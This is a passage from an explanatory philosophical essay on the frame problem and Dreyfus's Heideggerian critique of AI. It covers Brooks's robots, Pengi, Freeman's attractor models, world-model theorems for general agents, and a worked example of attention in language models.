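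Later solutions avoid this result. Raymond Reiter's solution uses one statement for each property. For example, a thing has a certain colour after an action if the action was painting it that colour, or if it already had the colour and the action was not painting it a different one. This one statement covers moving, lifting and every other action, so 50 statements replace the 4,900. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the narrow frame problem is more or less solved.

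Reiter's statement works only if painting is the only thing that changes colours, and the programmer has to know that. In the 1986 restatement, *The Frame Problem Today*, moving a block "normally" leaves colours unchanged. The word "normally" raises the broad frame problem of finding what is relevant among everything one knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of where the cup is, but not of the date or the colour of the teapot. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Checking every stored fact after every movement would take too long, but updating only the facts about the cup would miss the spoon. What matters also depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is ready to fill, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf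 is clear.

Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' wider objections "merely superficially related" to the original difficulty. He is right that the two problems are distinct, since researchers solved the narrow one without solving the broad one. Philosophers borrowed the name for the broad problem, but that doesn't make it any easier to solve.

### Dreyfus's regress

According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's students at MIT in the 1960s told him that computers had made the philosophical theories he was teaching obsolete. After studying Newell and Simon's work, he concluded that AI researchers had unknowingly adopted those theories, including Descartes's view that the mind works with representations.

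Dreyfus's argument begins with what things are for. A programmer might add to the party frame that candles are for blowing out. This gives the program one more fact about candles, and Heidegger had made the same objection to adding values to bare objects. To connect the candles with the cake, the song and the wish, the programmer needs further facts, and each of those has to be connected with others. The program ends up with a large collection of facts, and Dreyfus denies that such a collection can ever amount to a situation that someone is in.

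The program then has to select from its collection. Minsky expected a few million facts to be enough for common sense, but Dreyfus thought the number mattered less than knowing which facts to use. Jack's kite matters when Jane is choosing a present, but the colour of his front door matters only if she is looking for his house. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus gives the example of betting on a horse. The horse's age, its jockey and its past results are usually enough. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and an experienced bettor who hears of this sees its importance.

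Minsky's frames were meant to solve the problem of selection, since a party frame lists what normally matters at parties. But the program first has to use features such as balloons, cake and children to identify the situation as a party and not a shop that sells balloons. Dreyfus argues that picking out those features as the important ones already requires some idea of the situation. If that idea comes from another frame, the program has to select that frame too, and so on without end.

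Dreyfus thinks people avoid the regress because they never have to work their way into a situation from outside. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher is drawn to open the windows and ignores the chalk dust in the corners. The teacher also takes for granted that writing "open windows" on the blackboard will not open them. The teacher needs no rule to exclude that possibility, because it never comes up. In his view, years of dealing with similar rooms have changed what the teacher notices.

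### Fodor and Winograd

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the view that thinking is computation over symbols, but he had a similar worry. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception depends largely on specialised systems that each use limited information, but that anything a person knows could bear on what she comes to believe. A detective, for example, may solve a case because she remembers something about tides. Fodor wrote that if someone like Dreyfus asked why a digital computer should be able to simulate this kind of thinking, "the answering silence would be deafening".

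Fast retrieval does not remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but someone first has to realise that the two are worth looking up together. McDermott replied to Fodor that people also fail to foresee the consequences of what they do, so a program need not be perfect. Fodor answered that human limits do not explain where the limits should lie. Jane may forget that Jack has a kite, but she does not spend the afternoon thinking about his front door, and a theory has to explain why she makes the first kind of mistake and not the second.

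Fodor also saw that the rule "most things stay the same" depends on what one counts as a thing or a property. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching it off then changes every particle in the universe, because they all stop being fridgeons. It is hard to say what is wrong with fridgeons except that nobody has any use for them. This supports Dreyfus's claim that a list of facts already reflects the interests of whoever drew it up.

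Fodor and Dreyfus drew different conclusions. Fodor thought science did not yet understand how people form beliefs in general, and he kept the computational theory for the specialised systems. Dreyfus thought the theory was wrong from the start.

Terry Winograd's change of mind is striking because he had written one of the most admired programs in symbolic AI. SHRDLU, finished around 1970, obeyed typed English commands about coloured blocks on a screen. Researchers hoped to extend such "microworlds" step by step until they covered ordinary life. According to *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, Winograd lost faith in this approach and began teaching Heidegger to computer scientists at Stanford.

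In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Fernando Flores imagine someone asking whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The answer "Yes, in the cells of the eggplant" is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. Winograd and Flores doubted that a programmer could anticipate everything that determines what "water" means on a given occasion. They proposed that designers build tools to help people coordinate their work instead of trying to build machines that understand. Winograd had worked on symbolic AI himself, so his testimony about its difficulties is valuable, but it cannot show that nobody would overcome them.

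### Does the regress stop?

Dreyfus's regress depends on the assumption that a program can recognise a situation only by using another frame to select the relevant features. Minsky did not accept this. He himself asked how a program could find the right frame, and suggested that partial evidence is enough to call one up. The program then tests whether the frame fits. If it does not, the way it fails can suggest a replacement. For instance, something that meets every condition for a chair but is much too small may be a toy.

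On this account, the program begins with a guess and corrects it, much as the walker at twilight in Sheehan's example first sees a deer and then a bush. No broader frame has to come first, so the regress does not prove that frames cannot work. Minsky admitted, however, that his scheme was incomplete. He asked whether the world is regular enough for questions prepared in advance to work smoothly, and thought the answer was "mixed".

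A regress of rules can also end in a mechanism. A computer does not need an instruction for how to follow each instruction, because at the lowest level its circuits simply carry them out. A smoke alarm reacts to smoke without following a rule that smoke is relevant. Dreyfus needs something like this to explain why people escape the regress, since he says that recognition ends in skill and not in a further rule. If skill can end the regress in people, some other process could end it in a machine.

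The remaining part of the argument is that this process must respond to the right things, unlike a smoke alarm that goes off when someone makes toast. Handling Jack's kite, the jockey's quarrel and the water in the refrigerator takes a mechanism that is sensitive to an enormous range of circumstances, and Dreyfus was right that nobody knew how to write one by hand. That is a serious objection to a research programme, but it doesn't show that such a mechanism is impossible.

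### Explicit rules and other kinds of computation

Dreyfus's argument concerns programs that store statements about the world and apply rules to them, but not all programs work this way. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network of simple units that learned to sort patterns by changing the strength of its connections, without being given definitions of the patterns. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections had severe limits. Most researchers concluded that the approach was finished, although the proofs did not apply to networks with more layers.

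Researchers had returned to such networks by the 1980s. Dreyfus and Dreyfus discuss one by Geoffrey Hinton that learned the relationships within families. After training, some of its units responded roughly to features people would mention, such as a person's generation, but most had no meaning anyone could put into words. Training it on one more relationship could change what some units responded to. Nothing in the network corresponds to the stored sentence "Jack has a kite", yet the network runs on an ordinary computer.

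The computational account of intelligence is easy to confuse with symbolic AI because all digital computers manipulate symbols in one sense. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that the zeros and ones inside a machine are uninterpreted, whereas the symbols of symbolic AI are supposed to stand for things such as kites and parties. A computer running a trained network manipulates zeros and ones according to strict rules, but those rules are about arithmetic, not parties. So the computational account can be true even if symbolic AI is false.

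The argument therefore bears mainly on Newell and Simon's claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. If people recognise situations without applying rules to stored facts, then intelligence does not require symbols of their kind. Dreyfus's evidence for this comes largely from how coping feels, and people may apply rules without being aware of it. The success of trained networks would be better evidence, because it would show that a system can behave intelligently without such rules, though not that people do. His only evidence against the claim that symbol systems are sufficient is their record of failure, which could have changed with larger programs.

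Heidegger warns that a formal description of a workshop may lose what matters in it, but this adds little to the argument against thinking being computation over symbols. Even if nobody can give a complete theory of what it is to be at home in a workshop, some computation might still make something at home there, just as children can learn a language even if no linguist can write a complete grammar of it.

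Dreyfus conceded much of this. He thought trained networks might vindicate Heidegger, and he later hoped a computer could model the brain activity Freeman had described. Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, complains that he conceded too much. Sharkey, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, thinks intelligence involves conscious acts of understanding, which no series of electrical events amounts to. If that is right, neither symbol systems nor networks could think. But the objection relies on an account of consciousness, which Heidegger avoided treating as basic, and Dreyfus could not have used the objection without giving up much of his own view.

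### Could a computer have a world?

Two philosophers have argued that Heidegger's view leaves room for a computer with a mind. One is Mark Okrent, in his 1996 paper *Why the Mind Isn't a Program (But Some Digital Computer Might Have a Mind)*. For a Heideggerian, having a mind means acting in a world for the sake of something. Running a program does not guarantee this, since the same program could run on a machine that does not act this way, but it does not prevent it either. Similarly, a goalkeeper's save consists of muscle movements, even though the same movements in an empty field would not be a save.

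Beth Preston, in *Heidegger and Artificial Intelligence* (1993), also denies that Heidegger's account rules out machine intelligence. On her reading, the intelligence of everyday activity lies partly in the interaction between a person and well-arranged surroundings. A cook does not need to remember where everything is if the knives are always beside the bread. A machine could in principle rely on its surroundings in a similar way, so its designers would not have to give it a complete model of the kitchen.

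Okrent's argument fits the text of *Being and Time* well, because Heidegger defines Dasein without mentioning a brain or a body. However, the argument makes the question harder to settle in practice. An engineer can check whether a program runs correctly, but it is much less clear how to check whether anything matters to a machine.

Dreyfus thought that a machine would need something very like a human body. The sociologist Harry Collins disputed this in *Embedded or Embodied?*, his 1996 review of Dreyfus's work. He discussed Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. Other people had read to her all her life, and she spoke with intelligence and wit about a world she had hardly handled. Collins concluded that she had learned what she knew by taking part in conversation. In his view, a computer mainly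 lacks membership of a society, and its lack of a body matters much less.

Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body. She had feelings, people moved her about, and she could tell what was inside her from what was outside. This is correct, but it weakens his position, because a body that does so little can hardly be what teaches a person about hammers and doors. But Collins cannot use her case to show that no body is needed. It supports the view that a person can acquire a great deal of common sense through language, provided that other people have the bodily skills and talk about them. Heidegger would not have found this strange, since he thought that other people and their language were part of the world from the beginning.

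### Dreyfus's record

Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do, and Minsky expected the main problem of AI to be largely solved within a generation. Dreyfus was right to doubt both these predictions and the method. From 1984 the Cyc project employed people to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, and *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* reports that critics found its results unimpressive for the resources used. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that neural networks deserved another chance, long before most people in computing agreed.

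Dreyfus's forecasts about particular abilities were less accurate. According to Sharkey, he held that recognising artistic styles and human faces took a kind of insight "beyond the reach of digital machines". Computers now do both routinely. He also observed that chess players focus on a promising part of the board rather than examining every possibility. This was a good description of people, but in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining around 200 million positions a second.

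Dreyfus was partly right about machine translation. He said that a dictionary and a grammar would never be enough, because the meaning of words depends on the situation. "Stay near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to an astronaut on the moon. Programs that relied on dictionaries and grammars did translate badly, but programs trained on large amounts of text now translate well without the body and the needs that he considered essential. Language models also do well on at least some tests of relevance, such as the one in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025).

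In most of these cases, Dreyfus had a good argument against hand-written rules but drew a conclusion about digital computers in general. Papert, his fiercest critic at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reprinted by The Daily Papert, that people praised Dreyfus because they liked his conclusions and did not care about the quality of his arguments. Half a century later, Dreyfus's arguments against hand-written rules have held up better than his conclusions about computers.

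## Can machines be built along Heidegger's lines?

While most AI researchers were still trying to write down common sense as facts and rules, a few began building machines that stored no such facts. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus reviewed several of these efforts and asked whether any came close to what Heidegger had described. Dreyfus had played a part in this history himself, giving a talk called "Why AI Researchers should study Being and Time" at MIT's AI laboratory in March 1986. Graduate students there had invited him, although the laboratory had long been hostile to him.

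### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, who worked at the same laboratory, published his criticism of planning robots that year. These robots built an internal description of a room, used it to work out a plan, and then carried out the plan. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan no longer fit the room. Brooks's robots kept no such description. They repeatedly read their sensors and responded to what they found, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". Dreyfus had written something very similar in 1972, but Brooks denies that Heidegger influenced him.

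Brooks built each robot in layers. In one of the first, the lowest layer used sonar to keep the robot away from obstacles. A second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors without going through a central reasoner, and a higher layer could override a lower one.

A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices, but no part of it contained a plan for fetching a can. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took it and carried on as if it had found the can itself.

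Dreyfus calls this an important advance, because such robots cannot fall behind events. But he compares them to ants. They respond to a few fixed features of their surroundings, and nothing that happens to them changes what they respond to. Herbert can easily find what is relevant because its designer decided in advance that only a handful of things could be. Dreyfus thinks Brooks avoided the frame problem rather than solving it.

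Brooks then went straight from insect-like robots to a humanoid one. With Dennett and others he began to build Cog, which was supposed to speak, handle objects and explore. By 2007 it was in a museum, and according to Dreyfus it had achieved none of its goals. Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus blamed the assumption that one can reach human intelligence by adding to what an insect does, and he repeats his brother's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is on the way to the moon. The comparison is unfair to Brooks, because evolution did get from very simple animals to people by small steps, and Dreyfus himself thinks that human intelligence rests on a way of coping that we share with animals. But Dreyfus is right that nobody knew which steps to take after Herbert.

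Brooks's position on representation was more moderate than his slogan. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later reply in which he says his robots may contain "representations which are partial models of the world", though not explicit representations of goals. Others doubted that AI needed robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes that researchers build agents that work in operating systems and databases, which are also real environments and much cheaper to experiment with. Heidegger's distinction between a world and a physical space gives this proposal some support, since people can be at home in an office's files as well as in a workshop. But those files matter to the people who use them, and it is unclear whether they would matter to the program.

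### Pengi

In *Pengi* (1987), Philip Agre and David Chapman, then students at MIT, described a program that plays the video game Pengo. Heidegger had directly influenced the program. The player controls a penguin on a board full of ice cubes and bees. Bees kill the penguin by stinging it, and either side can kick an ice cube, which slides and kills any creature it hits.

A conventional program would have given every object a name, such as BEE-34, and kept a record of where each one was. Pengi uses what Agre calls *deictic representations*, which pick out a thing by its role in what the player is doing, such as *the-bee-I-am-attacking*. If the penguin turns from one bee to another, the representation applies to the new bee, and so does everything Pengi can do about a bee under attack. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, says that Heidegger's account of worldhood influenced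 the idea. One of his illustrations is the statement "The hammer I am using is too heavy".

One object can fill two roles. Agre was drinking coffee outdoors when a breeze lifted his newspaper, so he put his mug on it. Later he picked up the mug to take a sip, and the paper blew away. He was treating the mug as the thing he was drinking from and had forgotten that it was also the paperweight.

Pengi's best move begins when a bee is not in line with any ice cube, so that no single kick can hit it.

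1. Pengi traces the path along which a nearby cube would slide. The path is clear, and a second cube stands at the end of it, where it would stop the first cube in line with the bee.
2. The penguin kicks the first cube, which slides until it hits the second and stops.
3. Pengi now registers a cube in line with a bee and nothing between them, so the penguin moves behind that cube.
4. The penguin kicks the cube, which hits the bee.

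Pengi contains no plan, although this looks like the execution of one. The part that selects actions consists of logic gates without memory, so at step 3 it makes no difference that the penguin put the cube there. If the bee has flown off by then, the cube is no longer in line with it, and Pengi does something else. A program following a plan would kick the cube anyway, unless it had instructions to check first.

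Dreyfus admits that Agre had understood the ready-to-hand better than he had. Dreyfus had thought of it as a class of things, namely equipment. The program Pengi deals with something only in terms of what it is *for* at that moment, without first identifying it as a thing, and Dreyfus came to think that this was Heidegger's point. He still considers the program a dead end. He says a rule determines its response when a cube comes close, so it has no skill and learns nothing.

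Pengi does more than this description suggests. It looks along the path before it kicks and abandons a move when a better one appears. But Agre concedes the main point, which is that he and Chapman chose the roles and wrote the visual routines themselves. If the bees started flying very differently, he says, Pengi could not form the new representations it would need. He also says that Pengi is "not truly in the world", because it always sees the whole board and nothing is ever behind it.

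Vera and Simon (1993), defending symbolic AI, argue in *Situated Action* that programs like Pengi are symbol systems after all. They have a case under Newell and Simon's 1976 definition, because a signal in Pengi's circuits depends on the bee under attack and makes the penguin behave in ways that depend on that bee. But the definition is so broad that a thermostat may also satisfy it. If a signal in a few logic gates counts as a symbol, Pengi is no evidence against the symbolic theory, but the theory also has much less content than Minsky's frames did.

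Agre later turned from the program to its surroundings. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill use "lifeworld" to mean an environment together with the conventions people maintain in it. A cook who always puts finished toast on the left-hand plate can see at a glance which slices are done and does not have to remember. This is closer to Heidegger's workshop than the game is, because the hammer in the workshop has a hook where it belongs.

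### Wheeler's representations for action

The philosopher Michael Wheeler argued in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) that a Heideggerian cognitive science already existed, in research that explains intelligence by how the brain, body and surroundings work together. Dreyfus had hoped that the failure of symbolic AI would show that Heidegger was right, but Wheeler thought that only the success of a rival programme could show this.

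Wheeler keeps representations but changes what they are like. One of his examples is a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built in France, which drove towards a lamp through a field of posts. As it moved, nearby posts crossed its field of view faster than distant ones, and from this it mapped the directions in which something was close. It combined the map with the direction of the lamp to choose a heading, then replaced the map with a new one. Wheeler calls such a map an *action-oriented representation*. It describes the surroundings only in relation to the robot, includes only what the next movement requires, and is then discarded.

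Dreyfus considers this "a regression to pre-Brooks GOFAI". He argues that all coping, even with a broken tool, goes on against the background of being-in-the-world, which involves no representation of any kind. He also argues that a system with representations has to find the relevant ones, so the frame problem returns. He says that Wheeler has no answer to this problem and only asks readers to trust his intuitions.

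Dreyfus is too quick about the frame problem. A program with a library of frames has to search it, but the French robot has no library. It makes one map from what is in front of it and uses that map. His case is better when a creature could be doing many things and something has to make it switch from one to another.

Wheeler accepted this in a 2008 paper, *Cognition in Context*, which divides the problem in two. Within one context, evolution or learning can fit a mechanism so closely to its task that irrelevant information never enters it. Barbara Webb's work on crickets shows how. A female cricket's ears and nerve cells respond to the sound pattern of her own species, so she can find a singing male without having to sort his song from the other noises of the night. For changes between contexts, Wheeler offers only a suggestion, much like Dreyfus's, to look to systems whose parts all influence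 one another continuously and can reorganise themselves.

The other disagreement, about whether the background involves representations, is partly about whether the background belongs to the person or to their nervous system. Heidegger was describing how things show up for a person. Wheeler can agree that someone walking through a wood represents nothing, and still hold that their nervous system produces short-lived maps of the trees. To rule this out, Dreyfus would have to infer the mechanism from the experience, and his descriptions of coping do not justify that inference.

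### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus found what he wanted in Walter Freeman's recordings from the rabbit's olfactory bulb, which is the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. Leidlmair (2008), in *Heideggerian AI*, describes Freeman's starting puzzle. A smell excites only a fraction of the receptors that could respond to it, and a different fraction each time, so the activity of individual neurons in the bulb keeps changing, yet the rabbit recognises the smell. Freeman found that the pattern of activity across the whole bulb stayed the same whenever the smell was the same.

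He explained this with *attractors*. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards by itself, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. All the starting points that lead to the same attractor make up its *basin*. The following equation, which is far simpler than Freeman's model, has two attractors:

dx/dt = x − x³

The equation gives the rate at which a number *x* changes, depending on its present value. If *x* starts at 0.2 or 0.9, it grows to 1. If it starts at any negative number, it goes to −1. Once *x* has settled, its value doesn't show exactly where it started. The starting point determines the result and then has no further influence. Freeman thought that the stimulus does the same in the bulb, so he denied that the brain goes on to process the stimulus into a description of the carrot.

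Learning changes the equation, for example by adding 0.1 to the right-hand side. The attractors then move to about 1.05 and −0.95, and the border between their basins moves from 0 to about −0.10. A starting value of −0.05, which used to lead to −1, now leads to 1.05. Freeman used this effect, in which one small change shifts every attractor, to explain his observation that learning a new smell alters a rabbit's response to all the old ones. In his model, the attractors are irregular patterns of activity across many neurons, not single numbers.

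A hungry rabbit sniffs about until it finds a carrot. Connections between neurons that were active together then strengthen, depending on how well the carrot satisfied the rabbit's need, and a new basin of attraction forms. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, activity in its olfactory bulb falls into that basin, and the rabbit is ready to eat. The whole arrangement collapses and forms again with each sniff, so the rabbit does not get stuck. If the carrot is hard to eat, the system moves to another attractor, and the rabbit may drag the carrot away instead.

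Dreyfus believes that this shows how a brain could respond directly to what matters. The patterns depend on what carrots have meant to this rabbit, so the rabbit has no store of neutral facts to search. He also uses Freeman's work to correct phenomenology. Merleau-Ponty had written that the body moves towards an equilibrium, but the brains Freeman describes never come to rest, and Dreyfus concludes that a skilled person, too, is always drawn on to the next thing.

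The evidence is much narrower than the conclusion. A rabbit that tells a few trained smells apart is doing something far simpler than the bettor who sees why the jockey's quarrel matters. Research on smell has also moved in another direction since Linda Buck and Richard Axel discovered the genes for smell receptors in 1991. Later work showed that receptors of one type send their signals to the same few spots in the bulb, so each smell excites a characteristic set of spots. This finding is compatible with patterns across the whole bulb, but it makes it less plausible that the details of the stimulus stop mattering once the bulb has responded.

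Dreyfus does not object to putting any of this on a computer. Freeman programmed his model, which Dreyfus says is possible because the brain jumps from one basin to another in separate steps.

He goes further in a footnote. Once the rabbit's brain has classified the smell as something to eat, the rabbit still has to get to the carrot. Freeman spoke here of the brain's expectations, which Dreyfus dismisses as bad phenomenology. He proposes to complete the model with *temporal-difference reinforcement learning*, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed for computers. It attaches to each situation *s* an estimate V(s) of the reward to come, and corrects the estimate after every step by the error

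δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where *r* is the reward received in that step, *s′* is the new situation and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the place next to the carrot has a value of 1. A place one hop further away then has a value of 0.9. If the rabbit makes the hop and finds wire in front of the carrot, a situation it has learned to value at 0.2, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.72. In the version Dreyfus has in mind, called actor-critic, this error corrects the estimate and also makes the rabbit less likely to choose the same movement again. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that some neurons in monkeys' brains respond much as δ does, so the proposal is biologically reasonable.

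It is also a considerable concession. Dreyfus is right that, under this method, the rabbit expects a reward without needing a picture of its goal. But V(s) is an internal state about the future that can be wrong, which makes it a representation by the ordinary definition, and a computation keeps it up to date. Dreyfus says in the same essay that giving any role to any sort of representation has so far been a dead end.

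### A body, needs and a culture

Dreyfus praises Freeman but ends with little hope that machines can be built along Heidegger's lines. What stands out to people depends on their size, way of moving, needs and culture. To act intelligently in our world, a machine would therefore need a model of a body very much like ours, with our desires, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thinks computers with such detailed models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

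Leidlmair reports his earlier argument for this requirement. Suppose a neural network has to learn to recognise the letter A. It must treat new letters as A's if they are similar to the A's it has already seen, but any two things are similar in countless ways. If a trainer corrects the network, the standard of similarity is the trainer's. If nobody corrects it, nothing makes it sort letters as people do. Dreyfus thinks that in people the body narrows down the possibilities. We hold a thing where we can see it best, and we see a slanting or distant letter as falling short of how it would look from the best position.

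The argument shows that something has to narrow down the possibilities, but not that it has to be a body like ours. A guide dog stops in front of a branch that it could walk under, because its owner could not. It has learned what matters to a body twice its height, though it works for food and praise and does not share its owner's culture. This supports a weaker requirement, that a creature must have some needs and be open to correction by people. Dreyfus's own example of the rabbit points the same way, since the rabbit has neither a human body nor a human culture, yet he uses it to explain the kind of significance that we share with animals.

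The philosophers Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein work in the same tradition but put less weight on the individual body. In *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (2014), they define affordances by the abilities available in a whole *form of life*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the shared practices of a community. A letterbox affords posting a letter because there is a postal service and people know how to use it. Only some of the countless affordances around a person are relevant at any moment, and a skilled person responds to several of these at once. A cook stirring a sauce is already half prepared to lift the lid of a pan that is about to boil over. On this account, people rarely have to switch contexts abruptly, because the next activity has begun to attract them during the present one. This describes well what a model has to reproduce, but it does not explain how the brain or a machine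 picks out the relevant affordances.

Leidlmair thinks that Dreyfus reduces Heidegger to a theory of practical skill and cannot explain how people come to know *that* something is so. This is a fair objection to the models Dreyfus reviews. Freeman's rabbit can eat a carrot or carry it off, but nothing in Freeman's theory explains how someone could put the carrot on a scale and state its weight. Heidegger cared about this step, from using a carpenter's hammer as a tool to regarding it as an object with mass. None of the machines in Dreyfus's review can take this step, and he does not require them to. That is a serious omission in a programme named after Heidegger, whose main question was what it means for something to be. It matters less to an engineer who wants a robot to clear the table. Sharkey's complaint that Dreyfus conceded too much to neural networks would not trouble the engineer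 either.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

Brooks's slogan also raises a question that mathematicians can work on. Could an agent be good at many different tasks without any model of its surroundings? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions it could not. The conditions are as follows:

- The environment has a finite number of states. An action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, which never changes.
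- It is possible to get from every state to every other.
- The agent always observes which state it is in, and it does not act at random.
- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as *n* steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", including goals that leave it a choice between alternatives. Its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate, not the error in Dreyfus's learning method.

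By a model of the world, Richens and colleagues mean a table of probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to each other state. They show that anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct the table, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is at most 10 per cent worse than the best possible one, goals of 51 steps give the probability to within about 0.11, and goals of 501 steps to within about 0.03. The table becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and can handle longer goals. Very rare events are an exception, since an agent can do well without having learned much about them.

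The proof uses goals that work like bets. For example, a door might stick and open on only 35 per cent of pushes. The agent's goal is either to step left and then have at most *k* of its next 20 pushes succeed, or to step right and then have more than *k* succeed. The agent cannot influence the door, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. A perfect agent steps right for every *k* up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. An observer can estimate from this switch alone that the door opens about 7 times in 20.

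Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that aim only at the next state, because their choices need not contain any information about the probabilities. They then trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last condition, but the reconstructed tables were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. An older theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) also seems to imply that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues regard it as much weaker, because it would count an agent as a model even if the agent did the same thing in every state.

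*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions. Agents may act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, because a worse agent could toss a coin between the two bets. They also no longer need to observe the state they are in. Cifuentes finds this result odd, since it holds even where all states look the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if delays counted against the agent.

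The theorem counts against the hope that machines like Brooks's Herbert could become generally capable without acquiring, in some form, information about what leads to what. It does not count against the machines Brooks actually built, since Herbert had one task and nobody could give it another.

Richens and colleagues are clear that they have proved that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Similarly, someone who noted for years which channel a ferry captain takes at each state of the tide could draw a chart of the sandbanks, but it would not follow that the captain uses a chart. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers now apply the term "world model" very widely, even to policies that contain a model only implicitly. In this sense the captain has a world model, and Dreyfus could agree. He objected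 to the idea that the mind consults a stored description, but he never denied that skilled people are sensitive to what their actions lead to.

The theorem concerns only which actions an agent chooses, so it does not bear on his claim about experience. Three agents could make the same choices while one was absorbed in its work, another was calculating every move, and the third experienced nothing. The theorem could threaten Dreyfus's stronger claim, that the brain contains no representations, but only if any information that an observer can extract from behaviour counts as a representation.

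The theorem's conditions also leave out much of what Heidegger and Dreyfus were talking about. For example, a carpenter who saws a board too short cannot return to the state in which it was long enough. More important, the proof starts from a complete list of states and from goals that refer to them. Whoever draws up the list has already decided what could be relevant, as Pengi's designers did. The theorem describes what an agent must have learned once that decision is made, but Dreyfus asked how anyone or anything makes it.

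## What do language models and learning robots show about the view?

Agre and Chapman decided in advance which roles a bee or an ice cube could play in Pengi. Nobody lists such roles for a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text by adjusting billions of numbers called parameters. If it picks out what matters in a conversation, it learned to do so in training. Dreyfus died in 2017, before such programs could hold a conversation, so others have had to work out what these programs mean for his argument and for Heidegger's.

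### How a language model weighs context

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, processes text. The program replaces each word or piece of a word with a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers. Words with related meanings have similar vectors. A step called *attention* then adjusts each vector based on the words around it.

For this step the program computes three shorter vectors from each word, called its query, its key and its value. When one word's query matches another word's key, the pair gets a high score, and the score determines how much of the second word's value goes into the first word's vector. For all the words at once, the formula is

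attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose someone writes "I'm thirsty. Does the refrigerator have any water?" To keep the arithmetic short, we use only three of the words and made-up vectors with four entries, so √d is 2. The query of "water" is (2, 0, 1, 0). To get the score for each key, we multiply the query and the key entry by entry and add the products.

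| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thirsty | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| refrigerator | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| water | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Each weight is a number in the fifth column divided by the column's total, 11.11. Two-thirds of what now goes into the vector for "water" comes from "thirsty", which makes drinking water a more likely topic than the water in an eggplant. If the person had written "It's Tuesday" instead, and the key of "Tuesday" were (0, 1, 0, 0), its score would be 0. The weights would then be 0.21 for "Tuesday", 0.58 for "refrigerator" and 0.21 for "water".

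A language model learns the connection between thirst and water through training, without anyone writing a rule for it. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the training with the words "Elephants don't play". An untrained model might give "purple" the highest probability of coming next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next word, "chess", and changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over text equivalent to about two million books. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 sets of queries, keys and values, and researchers only partly know what each set responds to.

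### Has attention solved the relevance problem?

Dreyfus argued that a program needs one frame to select the features that call up another, and so on without end. The attention mechanism in language models avoids this regress because it does not have to select features first. It scores all the words together by arithmetic, without needing a further rule. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, a Heideggerian critique of machine learning, Shakeri (2026) grants that attention appears to solve the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified.

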